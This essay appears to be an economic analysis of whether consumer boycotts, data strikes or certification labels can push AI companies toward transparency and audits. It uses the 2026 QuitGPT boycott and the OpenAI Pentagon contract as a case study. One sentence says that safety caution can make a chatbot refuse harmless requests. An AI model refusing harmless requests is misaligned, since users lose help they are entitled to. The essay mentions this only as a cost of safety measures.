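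Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and metered use of its models, and has never sold advertising. Its free users can hurt it only indirectly, by not upgrading, not providing data or not recommending Claude at work.

### Could users withhold their data instead?

In a data strike, people stop giving a company data it can use to improve its products, or delete what they have already given. Free users can take part. Some chatbots let people opt out of having their conversations used for training, so participants may not need to stop using the product.

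A film recommender learns from its users' ratings, so when many people withhold them, its suggestions get worse for everyone else too. Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such "data strikes" in 2019 and concluded that they could give people more leverage than an ordinary boycott, though organisers would face difficult trade-offs.

Chatbots are much less exposed because they learn mostly from material other than users' conversations, such as websites, books, examples written by paid experts and problems whose answers a computer can check. Deleting an old conversation does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and one person's request for help with a cover letter is easy to replace with another's.

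Each additional piece of data also tends to help less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of conversation data. Losing a tenth of the data would raise errors by only about 1%, and losing half would raise them by about 7%. The exponent is invented, but any similarly small one would make a strike by a minority of users hard to notice.

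A strike could do more damage if it removed data that the company cannot easily get elsewhere. Egan and colleagues suggest that consumers' conversations may be especially useful because AI companies generally do not train on data from business customers. Doctors or programmers who correct a chatbot's mistakes might be harder to replace than people asking for recipes. Strikers could also take their data to a rival, and the original company would then face a stronger competitor if the rival's model improved. But the strikers would be helping the rival, and they might know just as little about its conduct.

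### How hard would it be to give up chatbots?

Most users say they would give up chatbots for a month for a fairly small payment. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They offered each person a hypothetical payment to go without all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for a month. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500, and could only accept or refuse it.

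The researchers then estimated the share of people who would accept each amount. The median was about $11.40, so half of users would give up chatbots for that much or less. The mean was $124.50, almost eleven times as high, because a minority valued chatbots very highly. In the survey, 12% refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 adds 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. Some would presumably have demanded thousands, so the true mean may be higher.

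The median is a better guide to how many people a boycott could recruit. The survey asked about giving up every chatbot, but a boycott of one company leaves the others available, so the typical user should need even less than $11.40 a month to take part. But regular users' median valuation was about $37 higher than infrequent users', so the easiest people to recruit are probably those who use chatbots least. Many of them pay nothing, so a campaign could sign up half of ChatGPT's users without recruiting most of those who pay OpenAI.

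Users' attachment to AI is growing quickly. In July 2025 the median valuation was only about $3, though the mean was already $98. If this growth continues, organisers will find it harder to persuade people to give up AI altogether, but switching may remain easy as long as rival chatbots are about equally good. The survey found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI.

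Respondents were answering a hypothetical question about losing access, so the exact dollar amounts are uncertain. A quarter of them also said they had a paid subscription, compared with 2.9% in the card data. Some probably had one through an employer, but online survey respondents may also be keener on AI than most people.

### Where would they go?

Most paying customers who left would probably move to a rival, because they care more about having AI than about who makes it. That makes them easier to recruit to a boycott but does not guarantee more openness. Organisers tend to target the most prominent company, which may not be the most secretive. Suppose they target Larkspur, which publishes detailed test results, while its main rival publishes none. If 100,000 people leave Larkspur and 70,000 of them join the rival, the boycott has made things worse unless Larkspur gives in, because more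 people are now paying a company that outsiders know less about.

Organisers can reduce this risk by naming a preferred alternative, which turns the boycott partly into a buycott, but the reward for that company would be small. If a million people cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions and half of them moved to Claude, Anthropic would gain $120 million a year, or less than 0.2% of its revenue. And if they chose Claude because Anthropic had just released a better model, the company would learn nothing about how much customers value disclosure.

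Evidence from free apps suggests that many people would not leave. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026) describes a study of worldwide mobile-app use from May 2023 to December 2025, in which every major model release enlarged the whole market, with little sign of taking users from rivals. A free user can install Claude and keep ChatGPT, but someone paying $20 a month has a reason to choose one. Organisers who count downloads of a rival's app could therefore badly overestimate how many people have left.

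Consumers could also switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Weaker models are good enough for many everyday tasks. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer do not have to trust a company with their conversations, and researchers can test it without the developer's permission. But the parameters do not show what data the developer used, how carefully it tested the model or what it is building next. Many people would also find it easier to use the model through a website, and would then have to trust whoever runs the site.

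Some people would stop using AI. According to PYMNTS, a publisher that surveys consumers, 42% of personal users who had cut back said they preferred to do the tasks themselves, and 33% had found the tools less useful than they expected. Only 19% mentioned privacy or security. An audit might reassure some of them, but it would do little for people who prefer to do the tasks themselves.

Even people who want to give up AI entirely may find it hard to avoid. In 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone can stop opening Gemini, but leaving Gmail means telling everyone a new address. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, so losing chatbot subscribers would hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI.

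OpenAI sells its models to businesses that build them into their own software, and these businesses may have more leverage than the people who use that software. Someone who has cancelled ChatGPT might still get an answer from an OpenAI model when they contact their bank, with no way of knowing it.

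## What did the 2026 ChatGPT boycott achieve?

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., which raises money to support President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that some organisers also objected to the use of an OpenAI model in a résumé-screening tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants.

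The organisers, who described themselves as democracy activists, picked ChatGPT partly because they thought they could hurt it. In early February QuitGPT argued on its website that the chatbot was losing market share, that OpenAI was losing money and that many users didn't know about the alternatives. It conceded that Elon Musk's AI company was "way worse" but said hardly anyone used its chatbot, Grok.

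The campaign spread mainly through social media, and the organisers say their first Instagram post got 20 million views. The actor Mark Ruffalo shared it. In *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman told subscribers to cancel and free users to delete the app. Scott Galloway, a business professor and podcaster, was already asking people to cancel subscriptions with several large technology companies through his campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe. QuitGPT's organisers say he later narrowed his campaign to ChatGPT, partly because of their example.

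The boycott grew much faster after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose to strike without direct human oversight. On 27 February, hours after the government moved to blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so many people saw the deal as a betrayal.

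### How many people left?

The organisers' figures grew from thousands to millions within weeks, but the figures measured different things. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges from people who said they had cancelled or would cancel. Later in February, Futurism put the number of supporters at 700,000. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions and, in the next sentence, that 700,000 had committed to the boycott.

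QuitGPT's larger number included people who had only shared a post. A note on a later February version of its website said that "taken action" meant sharing on social media or joining on the site. The count reached 1.5 million around the time of the Pentagon deal and then 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* describes the 2.5 million as people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of their boycott. By April the count was 4 million, which the site said was based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app might therefore have been counted three times.

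Some writers then counted these supporters as lost customers. Bhargava (2026), in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott*, wrote that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch. *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the organisers by the whistleblower-support group Psst.org, says in its introduction that the campaign had mobilised over four million people to cancel subscriptions. In the interview itself, the organisers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations.

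Even 200,000 is an estimate, and the organisers did not explain how they made it. They also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so nobody could have observed such a fall. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times that. The organisers probably multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its revenue.

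App data give independent evidence that people were angry. Most of the widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the firm's finding that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February from the day before and averaged 200% above normal over the four days to 3 March. One-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

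A 295% rise means almost four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, but Lee does not give the number of deletions. Four days at 200% above normal would mean 160,000 extra deletions if 20,000 Americans normally delete ChatGPT each day, but 40,000 if 5,000 do. Some people who deleted the app were still paying, because deleting it does not cancel the subscription.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Sensor Tower estimated that American daily users of the app fell 13% on the Saturday, but much of that was probably the usual weekend dip, because the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Visits to the website fell more, to 17% below the previous week's level on the Sunday. Worldwide, daily users of the app rose 3% on the Monday.

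The protest faded over the following weeks but did not disappear. Futurism reports Sensor Tower's estimates that uninstalls were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had many more users in 2026 than in 2025, so uninstalls would have risen anyway, and this growth could explain a large part of April's increase.

Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, published monthly figures for the American market. The table gives each chatbot's share of daily users among the seven leading apps.

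| | January 2026 | February | March | April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by 3.3 percentage points in March, when the boycott should have had its greatest effect, and by the same amount in February, before the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of February that the share had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year. QuitGPT may have caused some of February's decline, but it cannot have caused the previous year's.

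ChatGPT's falling share also exaggerates how many people left, because the market was growing. Apptopia estimates that the market grew 5% in March. If ChatGPT had 42 of every 100 daily users in February, then in March it had 38.7% of 105 users, or 40.6, a fall of only about 3%. Its downloads rose 8%, but because March has three more days than February, downloads per day fell about 2%.

The bigger change was in which chatbots people moved to. Claude's daily users rose 167% in March, while Gemini, which had gained most from ChatGPT's decline in 2025, kept the same share. Claude's share kept rising in April, so many of its new users probably stayed. However, Statcounter, which measures how often chatbots send people to other websites, found that Claude's share of these referrals more than doubled to 2.91% in March, then fell to 2.66% in April (TechRadar, 2026).

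Many people who left ChatGPT may have come back. Apptopia found that each month, about a quarter of the people who had stopped using AI apps returned to one. If boycotters returned to ChatGPT at that rate, only 18% would still be away after six months. People who left on principle and found a rival they liked would probably return more slowly.

OpenAI's totals show no lasting damage. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports 1.2 billion by early November, up 200 million in two months. In December, Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reported more than 100 million paying users. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活用户破12亿，付费用户超1亿* (2026) adds that this figure includes accounts bought by businesses. The 200,000 cancellations the organisers claim would be 0.2% of 100 million.

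These totals may also count one person with several accounts or devices more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but any loss was too small to stop its growth.

### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract within three days. Altman wrote to staff on 2 March that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had approached a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, to rework the contract.

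The first version let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but American agencies can buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. According to Axios, the first version would have allowed analysis of purchased location records, web browsing histories and financial information.

The new wording closed much of that gap. The added clauses, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), forbid "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

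Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, who called the change "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. The word "intentionally" in the surveillance clause might not cover a programme that targets foreigners but also collects Americans' messages. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as permitting whatever the law permits.

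Outsiders can't see whether the Pentagon keeps to the contract. OpenAI says its system will let it "independently verify" compliance, but OpenAI does the checking itself, by running the models on its own cloud service, screening how the military uses them and involving security-cleared staff. That is better than relying on the Pentagon's word, but the public still has to trust OpenAI. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that Altman told staff the next day that operational decisions belonged entirely to the military. The Intercept (2026) judged that the company's muddled messages that week had raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

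### Did the boycott cause the change?

The boycott probably helped, but OpenAI's staff had at least as much influence. Many of them had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote in a post seen by nearly 500,000 people that he did not think "this deal was worth it". OpenAI could replace a subscriber far more easily than a leading researcher. Altman made his admission to employees before posting it publicly.

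Critics also identified what was wrong with the contract, which users could not do by cancelling a subscription. TechRadar quotes another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. The Decoder credits the revision to both employees' questions and users' cancellations. That is plausible, because OpenAI can see cancellations immediately and would have known by Monday how many users had cancelled over the weekend.

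OpenAI also gave up little by making this concession. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so the Pentagon had little reason to refuse. OpenAI kept the contract, which *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) values at $200 million. A company has reason to agree to a demand like this even if it expects a boycott to be small and short.

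Since the start of the year, QuitGPT had been asking OpenAI's executives to stop their political donations. This was its original demand, and by its own count hundreds of thousands of people supported the campaign. When Psst.org asked what the campaign had achieved, the organisers mentioned cancellations, Altman's admission, a rally and some resignations, but no promise about donations. By contrast, OpenAI met part of the contract demand in three days. That demand had the support of staff, lawyers and journalists as well as customers. The two demands are not fully comparable, because Brockman and his wife were giving their own money and OpenAI may not have been able to stop them.

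It is also hard to know how many people left because of QuitGPT. The Pentagon deal was on the front pages, and many people will have deleted ChatGPT without hearing of the campaign. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab (*AI, ethics, and global conflict*, 2026) that it was "not possible to say exactly" that the movement had contributed to the jump in uninstalls, though the jump seemed very significant.

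Claude's rise had other causes too. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) attributes it largely to product improvements and advertising, and notes that the app had been gaining since late January. Sensor Tower's rankings partly support this. Claude was 124th in the American App Store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, before the dispute peaked. But its American downloads then rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, too sudden a jump for gradual product improvements to explain. The protest seems to have sped up a shift that was already under way.

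### Why didn't the campaign ask for an audit?

QuitGPT's organisers did not ask OpenAI, in either February version of their website, to disclose more about its models, submit to an independent audit or obtain a certificate. They listed many complaints, including chatbots that encourage delusions and the environmental impact of data centres, but their only condition for ending the boycott was about donations. After the Pentagon deal they added that OpenAI must refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

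The organisers told Psst.org that they would stop "only once those demands are met and verified", but did not say who would verify them. Anyone can look up donations to MAGA Inc. in public records, but verifying that the military was not using a classified system for surveillance would take an audit by an inspector with a security clearance and access to OpenAI's records. The organisers did not ask for an audit.

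Other critics came closer. Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* (2026) reports that protesters outside OpenAI's offices on 3 March wanted a public, legally binding commitment. According to Nolan, some OpenAI staff and independent analysts wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees. That audit would have been narrow and its results not public, but it was the most specific request for outside checking in the dispute.

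A boycott over safety was possible. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*, a 2024 proposal on the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI had broken its promises of computing power for safety research and had made employees sign agreements not to criticise it. It suggested a petition on which each person could choose what OpenAI must do to win them back. A company could use such a petition to see how many customers each concession would recover. If 60,000 of 100,000 signers would return for an audit and only 10,000 for a new whistleblower policy, the company would know to start with the audit. But the proposal attracted far fewer supporters than QuitGPT.

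Donations and war are easier to explain in an Instagram post than audit standards, and they make people angrier. QuitGPT therefore shows that a campaign can persuade many people to switch chatbots, but it doesn't show that they would switch over secrecy. The people who left over Trump might only partly overlap with those who wanted OpenAI to have an auditor.

QuitGPT's recommended alternatives reflected these priorities. It suggested privacy-minded services such as Confer and Lumo, and named Gemini and Claude as corporate options. It did not compare the makers on how much they disclosed or whether anyone had checked their claims. Anthropic had taken a costly stand on two uses of its technology, which is a good reason to admire the company, but customers can't judge from it how well Anthropic tests its models.

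### Should people boycott the whole industry?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of chatbots, wants a much wider boycott. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 9 September 2026), he argues that AI companies are doing something dangerous without the public's consent and have no serious plan for controlling the risks. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

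Marcus worries about catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens or attacks on infrastructure, though he does not expect extinction. He thinks unreliable machines would cause these catastrophes, rather than excessively clever ones. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, untrustworthy AI until they can make it reliable. He would prefer the government to act but has lost faith that it will, so he calls a boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort". He would end it when the companies "get their house in order", but customers would find it very hard to judge when they had.

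Marcus expects the objection that Chinese developers would continue while American ones slowed down, and he answers that it is time to make a deal with China. A deal would solve the problem, but only governments can make one, and Marcus turned to a boycott because he doesn't trust the American government to act. A boycott might frighten politicians into negotiating. Until they reached a deal, though, the boycott would mainly put pressure on companies whose customers live in countries where people can organise boycotts.

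The China objection is weaker against a demand for transparency, because an American company could publish its test results or let in an auditor without stopping its research. Critics could still say that audits delay launches, but a delay of some weeks would set the company back much less than an indefinite pause.

Joining Marcus's boycott would also be harder than joining QuitGPT. Bregman argues that the most effective consumer boycotts are narrow and easy, and says leaving ChatGPT takes ten seconds. *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (KESQ, 2026), an article by a marketing firm, points out that people can cancel ChatGPT but cannot avoid AI altogether. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026), a programmer who shares many of the boycotters' fears, argues that people cannot boycott AI out of existence, though trying might help a little.

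Nothing in ChatGPT's growth that autumn suggests that many people followed Marcus. His essay had no petition or pledge comparable to QuitGPT's, so its apparent lack of effect is weak evidence about what an organised campaign could do.

An industry-wide boycott keeps customers' money from going to a rival that may be no better, but it also removes the threat of losing customers to that rival. If OpenAI alone agreed to Marcus's pause, its remaining customers might leave for companies that were still improving their models, so every company would want the others to go first.

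A boycott for audits could avoid this by letting each company end it separately. Suppose 100,000 subscribers leave each of three companies and promise to join whichever first accepts an audit. If each subscriber brings in $12 a month in profit, a company would gain $14.4 million a year by winning back its own customers and $43.2 million by winning all 300,000. Each company would then have a reason to go first, as long as the subscribers kept their promise and had agreed beforehand which audit would count.

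## Would buyers reward an AI company for being certified?

Campaigners would not need a boycott to get an AI company to accept an audit if the certificate brought in enough new customers. Audits would cost Larkspur, the invented chatbot company with two million subscribers, an average of $3 million a year, including the cost of delayed launches. Each subscriber brings in $144 a year in profit, so about 21,000 extra subscribers, an increase of 1%, would cover the cost.

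### Why might companies disclose unprompted?

Customers might take a company's silence as an admission of poor safety. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained how that suspicion could lead a whole market to disclose, a process known as unravelling. Suppose a laboratory tests the safety of three AI companies and gives them 90, 60 and 30 points out of 100. Customers know the three scores but not which company received which, and each company can publish its score or keep it secret, but cannot lie about it. If all three stay silent, customers treat each as average, at 60 points, so the best company gains by publishing. Customers then know that the other two average 45, so the company with 60 points publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the remaining company scored 30.

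*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviewed the evidence, particularly from health care, education and finance, and found that unravelling often does not happen. Campaigns for transparency would be unnecessary if it were reliable.

One reason is that customers have to notice a company's silence and hold it against the company. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could either reveal it to another player or say nothing. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which chatbot subscribers rarely get. In another experiment, people who saw no label about an AI product's data security and privacy trusted it moderately, whereas unravelling requires them to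 assume the worst.

Customers also have to understand what a company publishes. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, showed that if too few of them do, sellers may not disclose voluntarily. Mandatory disclosure would then help the customers who understood it, make no difference to the others and hurt the seller. This fits a system card full of test results that most subscribers could not interpret. A company gains little by publishing even excellent results, and can withhold poor ones without losing much.

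### A reliable company and an ordinary one

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models how this affects competition between two AI companies. Each company chooses whether to offer an ordinary model or a more reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer mistakes, which is worth v to each user, but it costs c more per user to run and is slower, which reduces its value to each user by d. A company with the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only a fraction L of buyers understands it.

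Everyone notices that the reliable model is slow, but only buyers who understand the certificate take its reliability into account when they choose. Before fixed costs, such as the cost of developing the better model, reliability therefore pays only if:

L × v > c + d

Buyers also have other reasons to prefer one company, such as familiarity or how well its chatbot works with their other software. The model measures the strength of these preferences by t. When t is high, each company can charge more without losing many customers to the other. If both companies are ordinary, each earns t/2. If only one is reliable, its profit before fixed costs is:

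profit = (3t + Lv − d − c)² / 18t

Suppose that v is $12 a month, c is $3, d is $1 and t is $10. If both companies are ordinary, each charges $10 and serves half the market, so it earns $5 per person in the market, counting the ordinary model's running cost as zero. A company gains by becoming reliable only if more than a third of buyers understand the certificate, because (3 + 1) / 12 is one third. The table gives monthly prices, and profits per person in the market.

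| Buyers who understand the certificate | Reliable company's price | Its market share | Its profit before fixed costs | Ordinary rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $12.67 | 48% | $4.67 | $5.34 |
| One third | $13.00 | 50% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $14.67 | 58% | $6.81 | $3.47 |

At 25%, the company would earn $4.67 by being reliable and $5 by staying ordinary, so it stays ordinary, which is bad for everyone else. Each user of the reliable model, including those who did not understand the certificate, would get $12 of benefit for $4 in running costs and delay. Across the whole market, the gain would be worth $3.86 per person before fixed costs, but nobody gets it because the company would earn 33 cents less by providing it. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

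At 75%, becoming reliable is worth an extra $1.81, so it pays if the fixed costs are lower than that. If they are $1, the first company to become reliable earns $5.81. Its rival, now earning only $3.47, does better by becoming reliable too, and then each earns $4. Customers are much better off, but both companies earn less than when they were ordinary. AI companies could therefore have a shared interest in preventing a certificate that each would buy if it were available.

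In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015) found that the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site increased demand more in categories where few other sellers had one. It also helped sellers with a short record more than established ones. If AI customers behave similarly, a certificate would be most valuable to a company when its rivals lack one, and a new company would gain more from it than OpenAI would. But eBay awards the badge itself and displays it to shoppers as they choose, whereas a chatbot subscriber might never see an AI company's certificate.

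### Which assumptions matter most?

The example may understate how profitable audits can be, because it assumes that reliability adds a cost for every user. An auditor charges about the same whether a company has one million customers or two million. If the audited model were as fast and as cheap to run as the ordinary one, c and d would be zero. The company would then earn $6.05 before fixed costs even if only 25% of buyers understood the certificate, and the audit would pay for itself if it cost less than $1.05 per person in the market. But some safety measures do add costs with each user, such as screening conversations for signs of misuse, which takes computing power. Caution can also make a chatbot less useful, because it sometimes leads the chatbot to refuse harmless requests.

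Zhang and colleagues also treat the market as one group with an average opinion of the certificate, but a company might charge informed buyers more. Suppose 25% of buyers understand the certificate and both companies can charge them a separate price. The reliable company would earn $4.82, which is still less than $5. If it could also keep selling the ordinary model to everyone else, it would earn $5.76. A certified edition for business customers might therefore raise profit when certifying everything would not. This works for a feature that can be limited to some customers, such as better data protection, but not for protecting the model from theft, which can't be limited in that way.

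The least realistic assumption seems to be that people ignore a certificate they do not understand. Many shoppers trust an organic label without reading the standard behind it. If people respond to AI certificates the same way, L is the share of buyers who trust the certificate, which could be much larger than the share who understand it. A careful company could then more easily recover the cost of being careful, but a careless company with a certificate that is easier to get would benefit just as much.

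### What about people who are not customers?

In the two-firm model, all the benefits of reliability go to the user, who gets a correct answer instead of an invented one. But if a developer stops criminals from stealing its model or using it to attack a hospital, most of the people it protects are not its customers. Even well-informed customers will underpay for that protection if they consider only their own interests.

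Suppose that $3 of the $12 benefit goes to the customer and $9 to other people. A better label could help every buyer understand the certificate perfectly, but they would still not value the other $9. The certificate would be worth only $3 to them, which is less than the $4 in extra cost and delay. The company would earn $4.67, the same as when the customer got the whole benefit but only a quarter of buyers understood the certificate.

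The gap could be far larger for the most serious risks. If an audit prevented $1 billion a year of expected damage, and that damage would have been spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person would gain 12.5 cents a year. The holders of ChatGPT's 100 million paying accounts would together gain $12.5 million, or just over 1% of the total. Each of them would also have an incentive to free-ride by letting the others pay.

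Some customers would pay to protect strangers, as some coffee drinkers pay extra to help farmers. Many more want someone to provide that protection. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 American adults, found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. People can consistently support a rule that would make every company pay for safety while declining to pay for it on their own, so public support for oversight is a poor guide to how many people would choose a certified chatbot.

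Legal liability could make up part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues subtract the damages a company avoids by being reliable from its extra costs. In the original example, if the reliable model saved the company $1 per user in expected damages, c would fall from $3 to $2, and the share of buyers who would have to understand the certificate would fall from a third to a quarter. Liability works even if customers know nothing about safety, and courts can award damages to people who never bought the product. Zhang and colleagues caution that too much liability can discourage useful services, and that some harms are hard to trace to one company.

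A certificate could also be useful in a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues point out that a favourable audit could help a company show that it followed good practice and that someone else, such as the user, was to blame. A company might therefore want an audit even if it attracted no subscribers.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

In experiments, certification labels make people say they are more willing to use AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the population by age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss label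 for digital services, told participants that the AI had earned it, and asked them to repeat the ratings.

| | Without label | With label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label helped more when the stakes were high, but people were still less willing to use a labelled high-stakes system than an unlabelled low-stakes one. The same people answered before and after learning about the label, so some probably guessed that the researchers expected a higher number the second time.

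The researchers also interviewed 12 people, whose answers suggest that trust can grow without much understanding. The label has 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Eleven of the 12 said that the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of fair user interaction. Some pointed out that the label did not show how often the AI was right, and worried that the label could lead to blind trust. Accuracy would presumably matter most to someone choosing an AI to diagnose an illness.

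de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a stronger design, in which chance decided who saw a label. In their first two experiments, with 128 and 232 people, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI that screens applicants. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simple label raised willingness to use such systems by 1.1 points in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second. In the second experiment, a label that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI increased trust more than the simple one.

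The effect was much smaller in their third experiment, with 846 people recruited to represent the British population. Average willingness to use the AI was 4.04 with the detailed label and 3.40 without it. The label moved the average from mild reluctance to indifference, since 4 is the middle of the scale. Unlike in the Swiss survey, the label's effect was not significantly larger when the stakes were high.

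The British experiment also tested whether labelling one AI system makes people less willing to use another that lacks a label. Participants who had evaluated a labelled AI rated their willingness to use a different, unlabelled AI at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among those who had seen no label at all. Unravelling depends on this suspicion of unlabelled systems, though the effect was small. It would probably be even smaller in a real market, because the researchers told participants that the second system had not received a label, and companies do not usually advertise that they lack a certificate. The suspicion could also be unfair to a small, careful developer that cannot afford an audit.

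### Do people care who does the checking?

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 British adults how much they would approve of a particular kind of certifier for eight uses of AI, including reading medical scans and setting insurance prices. Each person considered only one kind. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval was 4.79 for the government, 4.47 for a non-governmental organisation, 4.19 for a commercial auditor and 4.17 for the company's own declaration that it met the standard.

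The only statistically significant differences were the government's leads over the commercial auditor and over the company's own declaration. The researchers had picked Britain partly because trust in government was low there, so the result is more impressive than it would be elsewhere in Europe. It is also discouraging for AI companies that have pledged to hire outside auditors, because the public may give them almost no credit for the expense if those auditors are commercial firms.

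Other evidence is more favourable to outside auditors. In a 2026 survey experiment, 3,002 people evaluated companies whose descriptions varied in several ways at once, a method called conjoint analysis. They rewarded companies for having audits, and valued external audits more than self-audits. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government.

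These results may differ because people notice who did the checking mainly when they can compare. In the conjoint study, the companies differed in their type of audit, among other features. In the British study, someone who read about a company's own declaration had no external audit to compare it with, and may have assumed that the company had proper internal controls. Blösser and Weihrauch found larger differences between certifiers in a pilot study in which each person rated all of them. Like participants in the main British study, a subscriber looking at one company's website has little to compare it with, so a self-declaration may impress them almost as much as an audit.

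### Would people act on a label?

As in the surveys about ethical clothes and coffee, participants did not have to pay for what they preferred. They also did not have to wait longer for an answer or give up a chatbot they already liked. The researchers made sure that people saw the label and explained what it meant. In the Swiss survey, 81% said they would prefer an AI with a label, but that preference could disappear if the labelled AI cost more.

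Suppose Larkspur gets a certificate and raises its price from $20 to $21. Judging by card payments, an AI company that raised its price by 5% would normally lose about 23% of its paying customers. Larkspur's monthly profit per subscriber would rise from $12 to $13, so it could lose just under 8% of its subscribers without reducing its total profit, before paying for the audit. The certificate would therefore have to persuade about 15 of every 100 subscribers to stay when they would otherwise have left, and more to cover the audit. A Fair Trade label seems to have prevented a loss on this scale for one brand of coffee but not for another. Larkspur would do better to keep its price at $20 and try to attract the extra 1% of subscribers it needs.

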